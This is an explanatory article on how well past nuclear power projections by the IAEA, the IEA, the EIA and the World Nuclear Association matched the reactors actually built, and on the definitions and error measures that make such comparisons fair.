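# How Accurate Have Official Nuclear Power Projections Been? Checking Past Forecasts Against What Was Built

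## Who projects nuclear power, and what has actually been built?

Nuclear power projections estimate how much generating capacity the world's reactors will have, or how much electricity they will produce, in a future year. Governments, utilities, uranium miners and climate modellers rely on them because a reactor can take a decade to plan and build and may then run for half a century. Agencies have issued projections since the 1960s, and many of the years they covered have now passed, so anyone can compare the old figures with the reactors that exist. At the end of 2025, the world had 413 operable reactors with a combined capacity of 377.1 gigawatts (GW), according to *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026), a World Nuclear News report on the latest figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Reactors supplied 8.4% of the world's electricity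 that year.

### The publishers

Most of the figures come from five bodies. The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with ties to the United Nations, has published low and high estimates for the world and each region every year since 1981. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a separate organisation in Paris, covers every fuel in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, projects energy use for the United States and, in a separate publication, for the world. The Nuclear Energy Agency belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and works with the IAEA on a regular survey of uranium supply and demand. The World Nuclear Association, formerly the Uranium Institute, is an industry body whose members build, run and fuel reactors.

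Like the industry body, the IAEA has a stake in the subject, since its statute gives it the aim "to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to peace, health and prosperity. *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power*, the IAEA's 2007 history of its own series, names the IEA, the Nuclear Energy Agency, the industry association and the US Department of Energy among the organisations the agency consulted in preparing its estimates. The five publishers therefore do not work in isolation, and agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

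### Two ways to make a projection

The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2025) draws on the agency's own reactor database, the national projections that governments supply for the uranium survey, and the judgement of outside experts who meet once a year. Working country by country and project by project, the experts consider when each operating reactor will close, whether its owner might renew its licence, and whether engineers might raise its output (an "uprate"). They also judge how plausible each proposed plant is under both low-case and high-case assumptions. Future capacity is then today's fleet, less closures, plus uprates and new plants. Closures matter a good deal, because the experts assume that 156 GW of the capacity running in 2024 will close by 2050 in the low case and only 81 GW in the high case.

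In the low case, the IAEA assumes that current trends in markets, technology and resources continue, laws change little, and countries do not necessarily reach their nuclear targets. In the high case, its experts take account of climate policies and of what governments say they intend to build, as far as the experts consider this plausible and technically feasible. Both cases use the same outlook for the economy and electricity demand, which the IAEA produces with a separate model. The gap between the cases therefore reflects different judgements about construction, closures and policy, not uncertainty about electricity demand, although the agency acknowledges that this uncertainty could also affect nuclear growth.

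The IAEA still labels its projections "low" and "high", but the assumptions behind them have changed. In the early 2000s, the low projection assumed that existing plants would retire on schedule and that nobody would build reactors beyond those already under construction or firmly planned. By 2007, it also included life extensions planned at the time and made some allowance for governments' long-term expansion plans, to the extent that the experts found them credible. The 2007 high projection essentially assumed that all those plans would be carried out. A low projection from the early 2000s therefore rests on stricter assumptions than one from 2025, and a track record that combines them needs to account for this difference.

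The IEA and the EIA instead use economic models, into which their analysts feed population, economic growth, fuel prices, the cost of each technology and the policies they expect to apply. The model calculates how much electricity people will use, then selects power plants to supply it, broadly favouring the cheaper options that satisfy the constraints. Nuclear capacity is one of the results. If the analysts assume that natural gas will be expensive, reactors look cheap beside gas plants and the model adds more of them. If gas then turns out to be cheap, the projection will probably be too high, even if nobody misjudged any reactor project. Counting reactors reduces that sort of error but increases the risk of trusting announcements too much.

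In practice the methods overlap. Modellers usually enter reactors under construction and legally required closures by hand, since they cannot tell from costs whether a government will let a given plant open. The IAEA's experts presumably consider costs when they judge whether a project is plausible.

The World Nuclear Association also counts, but more generously. The *Executive Summary* (2026) of its latest outlook adds national targets to identified projects and assumes that existing reactors will keep running. The total is useful for showing what would happen if every government met its targets, but it is far from an estimate of what governments will achieve.

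The IAEA and the World Nuclear Association define "planned" reactors differently. The IAEA calls a reactor planned once a developer has applied for a construction licence, and at the end of 2024 it counted 41, totalling 39.7 GW. The association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* requires only approvals, funding or a commitment, and gives a 2026 total of 114 GW. The totals are from different dates, but most of the gap presumably comes from the definitions.

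### Projections, forecasts, scenarios and targets

A projection is a figure for a future year that follows from stated assumptions, whether or not the analyst thinks it likely. A forecast is a projection presented as what will probably happen, while a scenario is one presented as a possible course of events. Exploratory scenarios start from present conditions and follow them forward. Normative scenarios start from a goal, such as net zero carbon emissions in 2050, and work back to what would achieve it. A target is an amount of capacity that a government or group of governments says it intends to reach by a given year. An example is the pledge to triple nuclear capacity by 2050, made at the COP28 climate conference in December 2023 and now backed by 31 countries.

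Projections are often reported as forecasts. The IAEA states that its estimates "are not intended to be predictive", but Hunt wrote in the World Nuclear News account of the 2026 edition that nuclear capacity was "now forecast to more than triple by 2060". Capacity grows that much only in the high case, which the IAEA does not intend as a prediction.

Installed capacity is the maximum power that plants can deliver, measured in gigawatts. The IAEA reports it net of the power the plants themselves consume. Generation is the electricity they produce over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). The capacity factor is a plant's actual generation over a year divided by what it would have produced at full power all year.

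A 1 GW reactor running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would generate 8.76 TWh. Most reactors generate less because they stop for refuelling and repairs. The world average capacity factor in 2025 was 83.7%, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. At that rate, a 1 GW reactor generates 0.837 × 8.76, or about 7.3 TWh a year. At the 1990 average of 67.7%, it would have generated 5.9 TWh.

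The IAEA calculated that the rise in the average capacity factor from 67.7% in 1990 to 81.4% in 2005 added as much electricity as about 74 new 1 GW reactors would have. A projection made in 1990 could therefore have been too high for capacity but about right for generation.

### What the world built

The actual figures come mainly from the IAEA's Power Reactor Information System (PRIS), a database to which member states report data on their own reactors. Capacity and reactor numbers up to 2020, and generation for 2000, 2010 and 2020, come from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). The 2025 capacity is the IAEA figure in Hunt's report. The other generation figures are approximate and are marked "c."

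| Year | Reactors at year-end | Net capacity at year-end (GW) | Generation in the year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 168 | 70.4 | c. 330 |
| 1980 | 244 | 133.0 | c. 630 |
| 1985 | 363 | 245.8 | c. 1,300–1,400 |
| 1990 | 416 | 318.2 | c. 1,900 |
| 2000 | 435 | 350.0 | 2,444 |
| 2010 | 436 | 370.9 | 2,630 |
| 2020 | 414 | 369.8 | 2,553 |
| 2025 | 413 | 377.1 | c. 2,700 |

The generation figures for the early years are based on a conversion from exajoules to TWh. The IAEA's 2007 history gives nuclear power's energy contribution as 7 exajoules in 1980, 14 in 1985, 21 in 1990 and 29 in 2005. Reactors generated 2,626 TWh in 2005, so 7 exajoules corresponds to roughly 630 TWh and 21 to roughly 1,900. The same conversion gives about 1,300 TWh for 1985, but the IAEA elsewhere put that year's output at 1,400, so the 1985 figure is a range. The 1975 figure is the least reliable because it assumes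 that each gigawatt of capacity produced as much electricity as in 1980. The 2025 figure is the IAEA's 2024 total of 2,670 TWh plus the 1% growth it reported.

The 2024 total of 2,670 TWh includes the IAEA's own estimate for Ukraine's reactors, because Ukraine had not submitted its data. The agency's reactor statistics leave those reactors out and give 2,617 TWh. The IAEA has also revised its figures for past capacity. *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* listed 441 reactors and 375.3 GW for the end of 2010 in its 2011 edition, but 436 reactors and 370.9 GW in its 2025 edition. Nearly all the difference comes from four Japanese reactors that the agency no longer counts as operating on that date. Discrepancies of 1% or 2% matter only when a projection came close to the actual figure.

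The IAEA warns against calculating capacity factors from year-end capacity, as dividing one column by the other would do. A reactor that starts up in December counts in full, although it has generated almost nothing that year. The distortion is worst in years of rapid growth, such as 1985.

Most of today's nuclear capacity comes from a single wave of construction. Utilities began ordering reactors in quantity in the mid-1960s. According to IAEA data, construction started on 137 reactors in the 1960s and 305 in the 1970s, with a peak of 43 in 1976. Starts then fell to 136 in the 1980s and 29 in the 1990s, with none in 1995. These figures count a reactor from the first major pour of concrete, so they exclude orders that utilities cancelled before then. Grid connections followed years later, peaking at 33 reactors, or about 31 GW, in both 1984 and 1985. The growth in capacity in 1985 therefore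 reflected decisions made around a decade earlier, and by 1985 far fewer new projects were starting.

Construction starts fell from 43 in 1976 to 23 in 1977, before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The IAEA's history places the slowdown in nuclear power after these accidents, which is right only for completed reactors.

Capacity then plateaued, staying between 349 and 375 GW at the end of every year from 2004 to 2023, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend*. The largest annual change was a loss of 20 GW in 2011, the year of the Fukushima accident in Japan. According to the World Nuclear Association, 102 reactors started operating between 2005 and 2024 while 106 retired, and capacity grew only because the new ones were larger on average. Output was also barely higher in 2024 than in 2006. The IAEA's *Trend in Electricity Supplied* lists 2,661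 TWh for 2006, 2,346 for 2012 and 2,670 for 2024.

While the world total stayed flat, China's nuclear capacity grew from 2.2 GW in 2000 to 10.1 GW in 2010 and 55.3 GW in 2024. Of the 72 reactors connected to grids worldwide from 2014 to 2024, 38 were in China. Capacity in the rest of the world fell from 361 GW in 2010 to 322 GW in 2024, below its 2000 level of 348 GW. A global projection can therefore be close to the actual total while being badly wrong about both China and the rest of the world. In 2025, builders started work on eleven reactors, nine in China and two in Russia. Three reactors joined the grid that year and seven closed permanently.

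## Can a scenario be wrong?

When an old projection differs greatly from what utilities built, its publisher can reply that it was never a forecast. EIA (2016) states in its headline that the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the yearly US projection, "is a projection, not a prediction", and EIA (2026) makes the same point in the latest edition. The IAEA's estimates already carried their own disclaimer in the 36th edition, nine editions before that of 2025. If this reply is sound, checking old projections against outcomes is largely irrelevant.

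### The defence

The argument is that a scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held, for example if gas stayed expensive and governments left their nuclear laws alone. If a condition fails, as when gas becomes cheap, the outcome does not show that the scenario was wrong, because the scenario did not cover that case.

This is logically valid. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is refuted only if A happens and B does not. If A never happens, the statement is not refuted, whether or not B happens.

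At least one of a scenario's conditions will nearly always fail. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, illustrate this with independent, normally distributed inputs. Each input has a 5% chance of ending up more than two standard deviations from its expected value. With 15 inputs, the chance that at least one ends up that far off is about 50%. Correlation between real inputs lowers this chance, but a world energy outlook has far more than 15 inputs.

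The word "scenario" entered planning with the same understanding. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, used scenarios in the 1950s to show the US Air Force how a nuclear war might unfold. *The Future of Scenarios* (Galison, 2014) quotes Kahn's 1962 definition of a scenario as an attempt to describe "some hypothetical sequence of events". Thermonuclear wars were what Kahn called "unexperienced events", so planners had no record from which to estimate the odds. They could, however, work through the details and the points at which a decision might change the course of a crisis. Pielke's *Hits and Misses* reproduces a 1979 passage in which Kahn recalled that the RAND group chose the word "to deglamorize the concept", and that some scenarios reflected the real world while others did not.

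Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell around 1970. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) reports that Wack refused to attach probabilities to scenarios because managers already relied too heavily on statistical forecasts. Shell's planners wrote scenarios in which the oil glut turned into a shortage and the Gulf producers gained great power. A company could usefully prepare for this outcome even if it thought it unlikely.

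Alan McDonald, a nuclear energy analyst at the IAEA, defended the agency's figures in much the same way. In the IAEA statement *Nuclear power worldwide* (2007), he described the job as "not so much to predict the future but to prepare for it". The low and high projections, then 447 and 679 GW for 2030, showed the range of uncertainty people should prepare for. For example, a uranium supplier might want to know whether it could fuel 679 GW of reactors even if it didn't expect them to be built.

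A scenario can be useful for comparison even if its conditions never come about. In 2016 the EIA's main projection, the Reference case, included the Clean Power Plan, a federal limit on carbon emissions from power plants. A second case left it out. The plan never took effect, but officials could still compare the two cases to estimate how much it would have mattered.

### Replies to the defence

Outcomes can still test part of McDonald's account. If people prepare for a range and the outcome falls outside it, they have prepared for the wrong thing. The IAEA still calls its two cases "a plausible range" but adds that they do not span everything feasible, so a single outcome outside them would prove little. Repeated misses would be harder to excuse, but how much harder depends on how likely the agency thought outcomes were to fall within the range, and it does not give that probability. The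 chance of at least three misses in five independent outcomes is below 1% if each outcome has a 90% chance of falling within the range, but 50% if each has a 50% chance. The IAEA has itself claimed that outcomes stayed within its range, so it presumably accepts that hits and misses are evidence about the range.

A publisher that blames failed conditions also has to be clear about what those conditions were. In 2007 the IAEA gave two accounts of its low projection. McDonald said it assumed that everything under construction or firmly in the pipeline would be connected to the grid and that nothing else would be added. The agency's history of the series, from the same year, uses the looser definition, which allows for governments' long-term plans. Someone checking the 447 GW figure could reach different conclusions about whether the conditions held, depending on which account they used.

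To excuse a projection, the failed conditions must also have pushed capacity in the direction of the miss. At the end of 2025 the world had 377 GW, 70 GW short of that low projection with five years left. On the stricter account, one condition has almost certainly failed, since China had four reactors under construction at the end of 2006 and connected 38 between 2014 and 2024 alone. But extra reactors should have pushed capacity above the projection, so the shortfall must have another cause, presumably early closures or unfinished pipeline projects.

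Kahn's reasoning fits nuclear power less well than nuclear war. Nobody had fought a thermonuclear war, but utilities were running 244 reactors by the end of 1980, just before the IAEA began its series. Experts had evidence about how often projects finish and how long they take. Kahn also wrote stories, and a table of gigawatts is harder to read as one.

The EIA acknowledges that governments, industry and other planners rely on its projections. If a company enlarges a uranium enrichment plant for reactors that never open, or a grid operator builds a power line to a plant that is never completed, it loses the same money whether the publisher called its figure a forecast or a scenario. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen, 2021) argues that scenarios influence governments and investors regardless of accuracy, provided that people find them credible.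 It classes most scenarios commissioned by government agencies as predictive, despite the usual disclaimers. The article is a review based on a sociological theory of expectations, and it does not measure how much any scenario changed what investors did. But some influence seems very likely, because the publishers themselves offer their figures to planners.

Publishers of projections sometimes encourage people to read them as predictions. Rafael Mariano Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, said that the agency's rising projections "underscore a growing global consensus" that nuclear power is indispensable, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections* (2025). A year later, ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026) reported that Grossi "expects" that this "could" happen, which could mean either a forecast or a possibility.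 The higher figures may well reflect more ambitious government plans, but when anyone cites projections as evidence about the real future, it is fair to compare them with what happens.

Millett complicates the defence by pointing out that all forecasts are conditional. Someone who forecasts that a reactor will open in 2030 also assumes that its owner stays solvent and that no war intervenes. If failed conditions excused every miss, no forecast could be wrong either. Millett also reports, from more than 100 scenario projects, that executives rarely treat scenarios equally and tend to favour the ones that match their hopes. To counter this, Millett would attach probabilities to scenarios, a service Millett's own firm offers. The observation about executives is plausible enough even if one doubts the remedy.

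The defence weakens further when a scenario's conditions fail in edition after edition. Oil Change International, a campaign group, objected to the EIA's 2015 assumption that current laws would stay generally unchanged through 2040, arguing that this never happens over decades. The assumption may be a sensible baseline for judging a new law, but it is a poor guide to how many reactors will need fuel in 2040, and the EIA could have known that in advance.

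*Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about over 80 British energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009. Only one had energy demand near Britain's actual 2022 level, and most had demand well above it. Many also had coal plants capturing carbon at scale by 2022, when Britain had none. The paper argues that uncertainty alone should have spread the misses more evenly between too high and too low. This is suggestive but not conclusive. Scenarios from the same decade share economic forecasts and face the same later shocks, so these amount to far fewer than 80 independent tests.

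The EIA's practice is more sensible than its slogan. It regularly publishes a retrospective review that compares old Reference cases with what happened, partly to look for improvements. The latest review (EIA 2025) gives the error first and then explains it by changed conditions. For example, it attributes declines in coal use to cheap shale gas and environmental rules. It also reports that many of the EIA's high-growth cases were further from the outcome than the Reference case was.

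### Which test suits which projection

Different kinds of projection make different claims, and a fair test has to address the claim that the publisher actually made.

| Kind of projection | What to check | What a miss shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Its error | The forecaster misjudged the outcome |
| Exploratory scenario | Its error and its assumptions | The assumptions were wrong, or the reasoning from them was |
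| Low and high cases | Their coverage over many target years | The range was too narrow or in the wrong place |
| Normative scenario | Whether the world followed the path | Governments and companies did not do what the goal required |
| Target | Capacity delivered by the date | The government did not achieve what it intended |

For an exploratory scenario, the two checks work together. Suppose a modeller assumed gas would stay expensive and projected 120 GW for a country that ended up with 100 GW. The modeller reruns the old model with the actual gas price and gets 105 GW. The wrong price accounts for 15 GW of the error and something else for the other 5 GW, and the modeller cannot excuse those 5 GW by saying that the scenario was not a forecast. This method works only if someone has kept the old model. The IAEA's experts have no such model of reactor building to rerun, but they publish closures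 and additions separately, so a later reader can see whether they misjudged construction or closures. In the 2025 edition, for instance, builders add 320 GW by 2050 in the low case and 676 GW in the high case.

A publisher could cover almost any outcome by making its range wide enough, so width matters as well as coverage. Hunt reports that the low and high cases for 2060 in the 2026 edition are 696 and 1,284 GW. The 588 GW gap between them is larger than today's fleet. Yet even this range excludes a future in which capacity stays level, as it roughly did from 2004 to 2023.

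Scoring a normative scenario as a failed forecast would be unfair. Pielke, using data compiled by Lopez and colleagues, finds that nuclear output has trailed every normative scenario the IEA has published since 2010. That mostly shows how far governments and companies were from the path. It also has some bearing on whether the path was ever feasible, because each year of delay raises the growth rate needed in the remaining years. Doubling output in 30 years takes growth of 2.3% a year, but if output doesn't grow for the first ten years, it has to grow by 3.5% a year for the remaining twenty.

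The main difficulty with targets is deciding who is responsible for a miss. The World Nuclear Association's total of 1,457 GW for 2050 depends on every government meeting its goals, so a shortfall would count against the governments that set them, and against the association only if it had presented the total as likely. The World Nuclear Association's *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals* (2026) gives gross capacity, while the IAEA counts net, so comparing the two directly would show a shortfall even if every government met its goals.

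Some scenarios can't usefully be tested against what happened. Hughes, in a review of scenario methods, cites the view that what participants learn from the process can matter more than whether the scenarios are reliable. This may be right for executives in a workshop, but it does little for people who receive an agency's table once a year and had no part in making it. They can at least look for gaps before the target year arrives. *Toward a Calculus of Scenarios* (Builder, 1983) proposes a formal way for a scenario's defenders and critics to examine its omissions and inconsistencies together.

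### Scoring the explanation

Elder and colleagues would judge a model by whether it helps analysts find a cause-and-effect explanation that others can check without the model, rather than by its numbers. They regard the predictions of energy models as inherently unreliable and think no model can justify telling a society what it should do. In one of their examples, a model run showed that reactors with heat storage displaced wind farms, batteries and gas plants. That result was only a fact about the model, but the analysts then worked out the reason for it. With a larger turbine and a heat store, a reactor can shift its output to the hours of highest demand, which leaves the middle of the day to cheap solar power and reduces the need for batteries. Engineers and grid operators can test that explanation against real plants and prices.

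This position is quite hard on the agencies, even though it treats a missed number as no great failure. Elder and colleagues object that people give projections authority as if modellers could foresee the future, and publishing a table of gigawatts with a disclaimer attached encourages this. They also cite comparisons of old projections with outcomes as evidence that projections are unreliable, so their own case depends on somebody continuing to make those comparisons.

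An explanation can be true but not very useful. "Cheap gas discourages reactor building" would be consistent with almost any outcome, and a fuel supplier needs to know how many fewer reactors will be built. The proposal also suits the modellers at the IEA and the EIA better than the IAEA's experts. The nearest equivalent for those experts would be to publish the reasons for their judgements, such as why they expect a given country to finish its plants on time.

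Checking the reasoning behind a projection as well as its numbers would change some verdicts. A 1990 projection, for example, could have come close on generation only because reactors ran better than expected, which made up for those that were never built. It would look excellent if judged only on its error, even though the analyst had misjudged both the number of reactors and how well they would run.

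## Which baseline, outcome and error measure make a fair comparison?

The World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* compares two projections for 2020, both published in 2000. The IEA projected 323 GW of nuclear capacity, 22% below the actual 415 GW. The Uranium Institute, the association's predecessor, projected 395 GW, within 1% of the actual 398 GW. The two "actual" figures differ because the IEA reports gross capacity and the association reports net. Both errors are calculated correctly, but other defensible choices change them a good deal. For example, leaving out Japan's idle reactors makes the Uranium Institute's projection less accurate than a guess that capacity would stay the same.

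### What to count as the outcome

Gross capacity, which includes the power that plants consume themselves, is about 5% higher than net capacity. Some projections miss by less than that, so comparing a gross figure with a net one can create an error or hide one.

Old publications do not always specify whether their capacity figures are gross or net. The association evidently treated the IEA's 323 GW as gross, since the IEA reports gross figures today. But the IEA started that projection from 352 GW in 1997. The IAEA's *Critical Review of Uranium Resources and Production Capability to 2020* (1998) put net capacity at 353 GW at the beginning of that year, while *Nuclear power in 2000* (2000), an article in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, gave a gross total of 367.6 GW for 1998. The IEA's starting figure is therefore almost certainly net, and its projection presumably is too. That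 projection was 18% below the 392.6 GW net that the IAEA originally reported for the end of 2020.

When it is unclear whether a projection refers to gross or net capacity, it helps to divide each figure by its own baseline. The IEA projected that capacity would fall to 0.92 times its starting level. It actually rose to 1.13 times that level on both the net figures (347.9 GW in 1997 and 392.6 GW in 2020) and the gross ones (367.6 GW in 1998 and 415 GW in 2020), so the IEA's ratio was 19% too low. This method works as long as the gap between gross and net stays roughly constant.

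Idle reactors make a larger difference. Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and many have never restarted. The IAEA classes a reactor as in suspended operation if its owner has shut it down for an extended period, usually more than a year, and intends to restart it, but is not actively working towards a restart or has set no firm date. According to the IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026), 23 reactors with 19.7 GW of capacity had this status in January 2026, 19 of them in Japan and four in India.

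The IAEA's revision of its past figures made little difference for 2010 but a large one for 2020. The 2021 edition of *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* listed 442 operating reactors at the end of 2020, including 33 in Japan. The 2025 edition lists 414 for the same date, including ten in Japan. Total capacity for that date fell by 22.8 GW, to 369.8 GW, because the agency had reclassified reactors, nearly all of them Japanese.

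Even the revised series includes some reactors that were barely running. For 2015, it includes 20 Japanese reactors with a combined capacity of 18.1 GW, which generated 4.35 TWh, less than 3% of what they could have produced. World capacity also drops by 4.5 GW in 2019. The IAEA attributed that drop to Japan's permanent closure of five reactors that had generated nothing since 2011, so the capacity figures still included them for eight years after they stopped generating.

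Whether to count idle reactors depends on what the projection was for. The Uranium Institute projected capacity to estimate uranium demand, and idle reactors need no new fuel, so leaving them out seems fairer for that purpose. There is reason to include them when checking whether forecasters foresaw how many reactors utilities would build. A fair comparison gives both counts if they lead to different conclusions.

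The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives world capacity at the end of 2025 as 420 GW, which is 11% more than the IAEA's 377.1 GW. Including suspended reactors raises the IAEA's figure to 396.8 GW, and converting from net to gross capacity adds another 5% or 6%, which together explain almost all of the difference. A projection for 2025 could therefore look more than 10% too high or too low just because it was compared with a total that uses different definitions.

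Comparing generation avoids the question of whether to count idle reactors, because they produce nothing. The IAEA's generation figure for 2020 is 2,553 TWh in both editions, although its capacity figure fell by 6% between them. The IEA had projected 2,369 TWh, which is 7% lower. But the IEA's figure for 1997 is about 4% above an estimate based on the IAEA's data for 1995 and 2000, so the IEA was probably counting gross generation, which includes the electricity that plants use themselves. If so, the error is closer to 11%.

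On either basis, the IEA's projection was closer for generation than for capacity. It assumed that the average capacity factor would rise from 78% to 84% by 2020, and this overestimate partly offset its underestimate of how many reactors there would be.

Generation has the disadvantage of depending on what happened in a particular year. An executive at the French utility EDF said at an event reported by the IAEA that French electricity consumption fell by about 15% during the 2020 lockdowns. EDF also varied the output of its reactors more often than in 2019. Averaging generation over a few years around the target year would reduce the effect of such events.

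### Level or change?

The sum behind the IAEA's projections applies to any change in the fleet:

capacity in the target year = starting capacity + new plants + uprates − closures

If the outcome excludes suspended reactors, the sum also needs a term for reactors that owners suspend or restart. For example, the IAEA reports that the world began 2024 with 371.5 GW. During the year, utilities connected 6.8 GW of new plants and closed 2.9 GW, and two Japanese reactors restarted, adding 1.6 GW. That gives 377.0 GW, the agency's total for the end of the year, so uprates and other adjustments must have roughly cancelled out.

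The starting fleet is so large that a projection can get total capacity nearly right while getting additions and closures badly wrong. By the IAEA's revised count, capacity grew from 350.0 GW at the end of 2000 to 369.8 GW at the end of 2020. Utilities connected 85.4 GW of new plants over that period, so closures and suspensions, net of any uprates, must have removed about 66 GW.

If an analyst in 2000 had projected 150 GW of new plants and 130 GW of losses, the projected level would have been 370 GW, almost exactly right. But the projection for new plants would have been 76% too high, and the one for losses about twice the actual figure. A reactor parts maker relying on this projection could have expanded its factories for 65 GW of orders that never came.

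An analyst who expected no new plants and no closures would also have come close, projecting 350 GW, only 5% too low, but would have missed every reactor that utilities built.

The IEA's projection had the opposite problem. It was quite accurate about new plants but not about the overall level. The actual figures in the table below count Japan's idle reactors as part of the fleet.

| | IEA projection, 1997 to 2020 (GW) | Actual, end of 1997 to end of 2020 (GW) |
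|---|---|---|
| Starting capacity | 352 | 347.9 |
| New plants | +103 | +94.2 |
| Closures (actual figure is net of uprates) | −135 | −49.5 |
| Capacity in 2020 | 323 | 392.6 |

The projected column is out by 3 GW, probably because of rounding. The IEA projected 9% more new capacity than utilities connected, so it was slightly too optimistic about construction. Its projected capacity level was too low because it expected far too many closures. Even if the idle Japanese reactors are counted as lost, the losses come to about 72 GW, little more than half of what it projected. The IEA had warned that owners of reactors that did well in competitive markets would probably try to run them for longer. Someone who saw only the 18% error in the level might wrongly conclude that the IEA had been too pessimistic about new reactors.

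Checking additions and closures separately is therefore worthwhile whenever the publisher gives both. Errors in the change in capacity are usually better reported in gigawatts than as percentages. Capacity fell by only 1.1 GW between 2010 and 2020, and dividing by such a small number makes the percentage error very large for almost any projection.

### How to measure the error

The simplest measure is the signed error, which is the projected value minus the actual value, divided by the actual value. A positive error means the projection was too high. Averaging signed errors over many projections shows whether they tend to be too high or too low, but large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

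The mean absolute percentage error avoids this by ignoring the sign of each error. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which uses this measure under another name, gives an example. If the actual value is 10 and three projections are 11, 12 and 13, the errors are 10%, 20% and 30%, and their mean is 20%.

Percentages also treat high and low projections unequally. A projection that is twice the actual value has an error of +100%, while one that is half the actual value has an error of only −50%, although both are wrong by a factor of two. No projection of capacity can be more than 100% too low, but there is no limit to how far it can be too high. The log error corrects for this:

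log error = ln(projected value / actual value)

Doubling gives a log error of +0.69 and halving gives −0.69. For small misses, the log error is close to the percentage error, so an error of +5% becomes +0.049. The choice between the two measures matters most when projections are off by a factor of two or more.

The IEA's regional projections for 2020 show how much these measures can differ. The six regions in the table account for 309 of the 323 GW the IEA projected. The actual figures come from the IAEA's 2021 edition, which counts Japan's idle reactors.

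| Region | Projected (GW) | Actual (GW) | Signed error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 68 | 110.2 | −38% | −0.48 |
| OECD Europe | 97 | 110.4 | −12% | −0.13 |
| Japan | 67 | 31.7 | +111% | +0.75 |
| Russia and other former communist economies | 28 | 49.0 | −43% | −0.56 |
| South Korea and Taiwan | 29 | 27.0 | +7% | +0.07 |
| China | 20 | 47.5 | −58% | −0.87 |

The regional projections have a mean absolute percentage error of 45%, so most of them were poor. Their mean log error is −0.20, meaning that they were typically about 18% too low. The mean signed percentage error is only −5%, which makes the projections look almost unbiased, because Japan's large overestimate offsets several underestimates.

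Leaving out the idle reactors reduces Japan's actual capacity to 9.5 GW and raises its signed error to +606%. Japan's change alone raises the mean signed error for all six regions from −5% to +77%, while the mean log error becomes roughly zero.

For a range, the equivalent measure is coverage, the share of actual outcomes that fall between the low and high cases. The IEA published only one scenario in 2000, so its coverage cannot be calculated. The World Nuclear Association's 2015 edition gave a range. According to the trade publication NS Energy, capacity reached 429 GW in 2020 in the upper scenario and stagnated from a starting point of 379 GW in the lower one. The original figure for 2020, 392.6 GW, falls within this range, and the revised figure, 369.8 GW, falls below it. The association's starting point evidently included idle reactors, since the IAEA's revised total for the end of 2015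 is only 360.5 GW, so the original figure is the right one to use here.

None of these measures takes account of how difficult the projection was. An error of 5% would be impressive if capacity had tripled, but less so if it had hardly changed. Comparing the projection with a no-change benchmark, which assumes that capacity will stay at its latest known value, gives a measure of skill:

skill = 1 − |error of projection| / |error of benchmark|

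A perfect projection scores 1, one as good as the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0, with no lower limit. A no-change projection from 2010 would have missed the 2020 figure by just 1.1 GW, so a projection that missed by 5 GW would score −3.4, despite an error of little more than 1%. Adding up the absolute errors over many target years before dividing is therefore better than averaging separate scores.

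The benchmark should also use only what forecasters could have known at the time. This takes some care, because the latest data in the IEA's 2000 projection were for 1997, and the IAEA has since revised its figures for those years by a few gigawatts.

### Why ten editions are not ten tests

An agency that publishes projections every year soon has dozens to check, but as with the British scenarios of the 2000s, they provide far fewer independent tests. Editions published a year apart start from almost the same fleet and list of projects, and those with the same target year are checked against the same outcome. The Fukushima accident, for example, affected the accuracy of every earlier projection for 2020.

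Statisticians have a standard formula for the number of independent observations to which a set of correlated ones is equivalent:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of projections and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten editions are worth about 1.2 independent tests if ρ is 0.8, and about 1.8 if it is 0.5. These correlations are illustrative, but a high value seems likely for editions published close together. Different target years help only if they are far enough apart. For example, world capacity at the end of 2019 was within 0.2 GW of its level a year later.

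Editions of the same outlook can differ a lot, even though they are related. The EIA's world outlook of 2000 projected about 303 GW for 2020, according to figures in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, and the 2005 edition projected 411 GW. Compared with the original count of 392.6 GW, those are errors of −23% and +5%. Someone who chose only one edition could present the EIA as much too pessimistic or slightly too optimistic. To prevent this, a comparison should include every edition that meets criteria set before looking at the results, and should treat editions with the same target year as closely related evidence.

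### The projections of 2000, rescored

The two projections the World Nuclear Association compared can now be checked using matching definitions. All figures below are net, and the benchmark is the 350.0 GW that existed at the end of 2000.

| Projection for 2020 | GW | Error with idle reactors counted | Error with idle reactors left out | Skill with idle reactors counted | Skill with idle reactors left out |
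|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 323 | −18% | −13% | −0.63 | −1.36 |
| Uranium Institute | 395 | +1% | +7% | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| No change | 350 | −11% | −5% | 0 | 0 |

The Uranium Institute did better than the IEA on both counts, so the association ranked them correctly, but the gap is much smaller than its comparison suggests. With idle reactors left out, the Institute's forecast was 7% too high and the IEA's was 13% too low.

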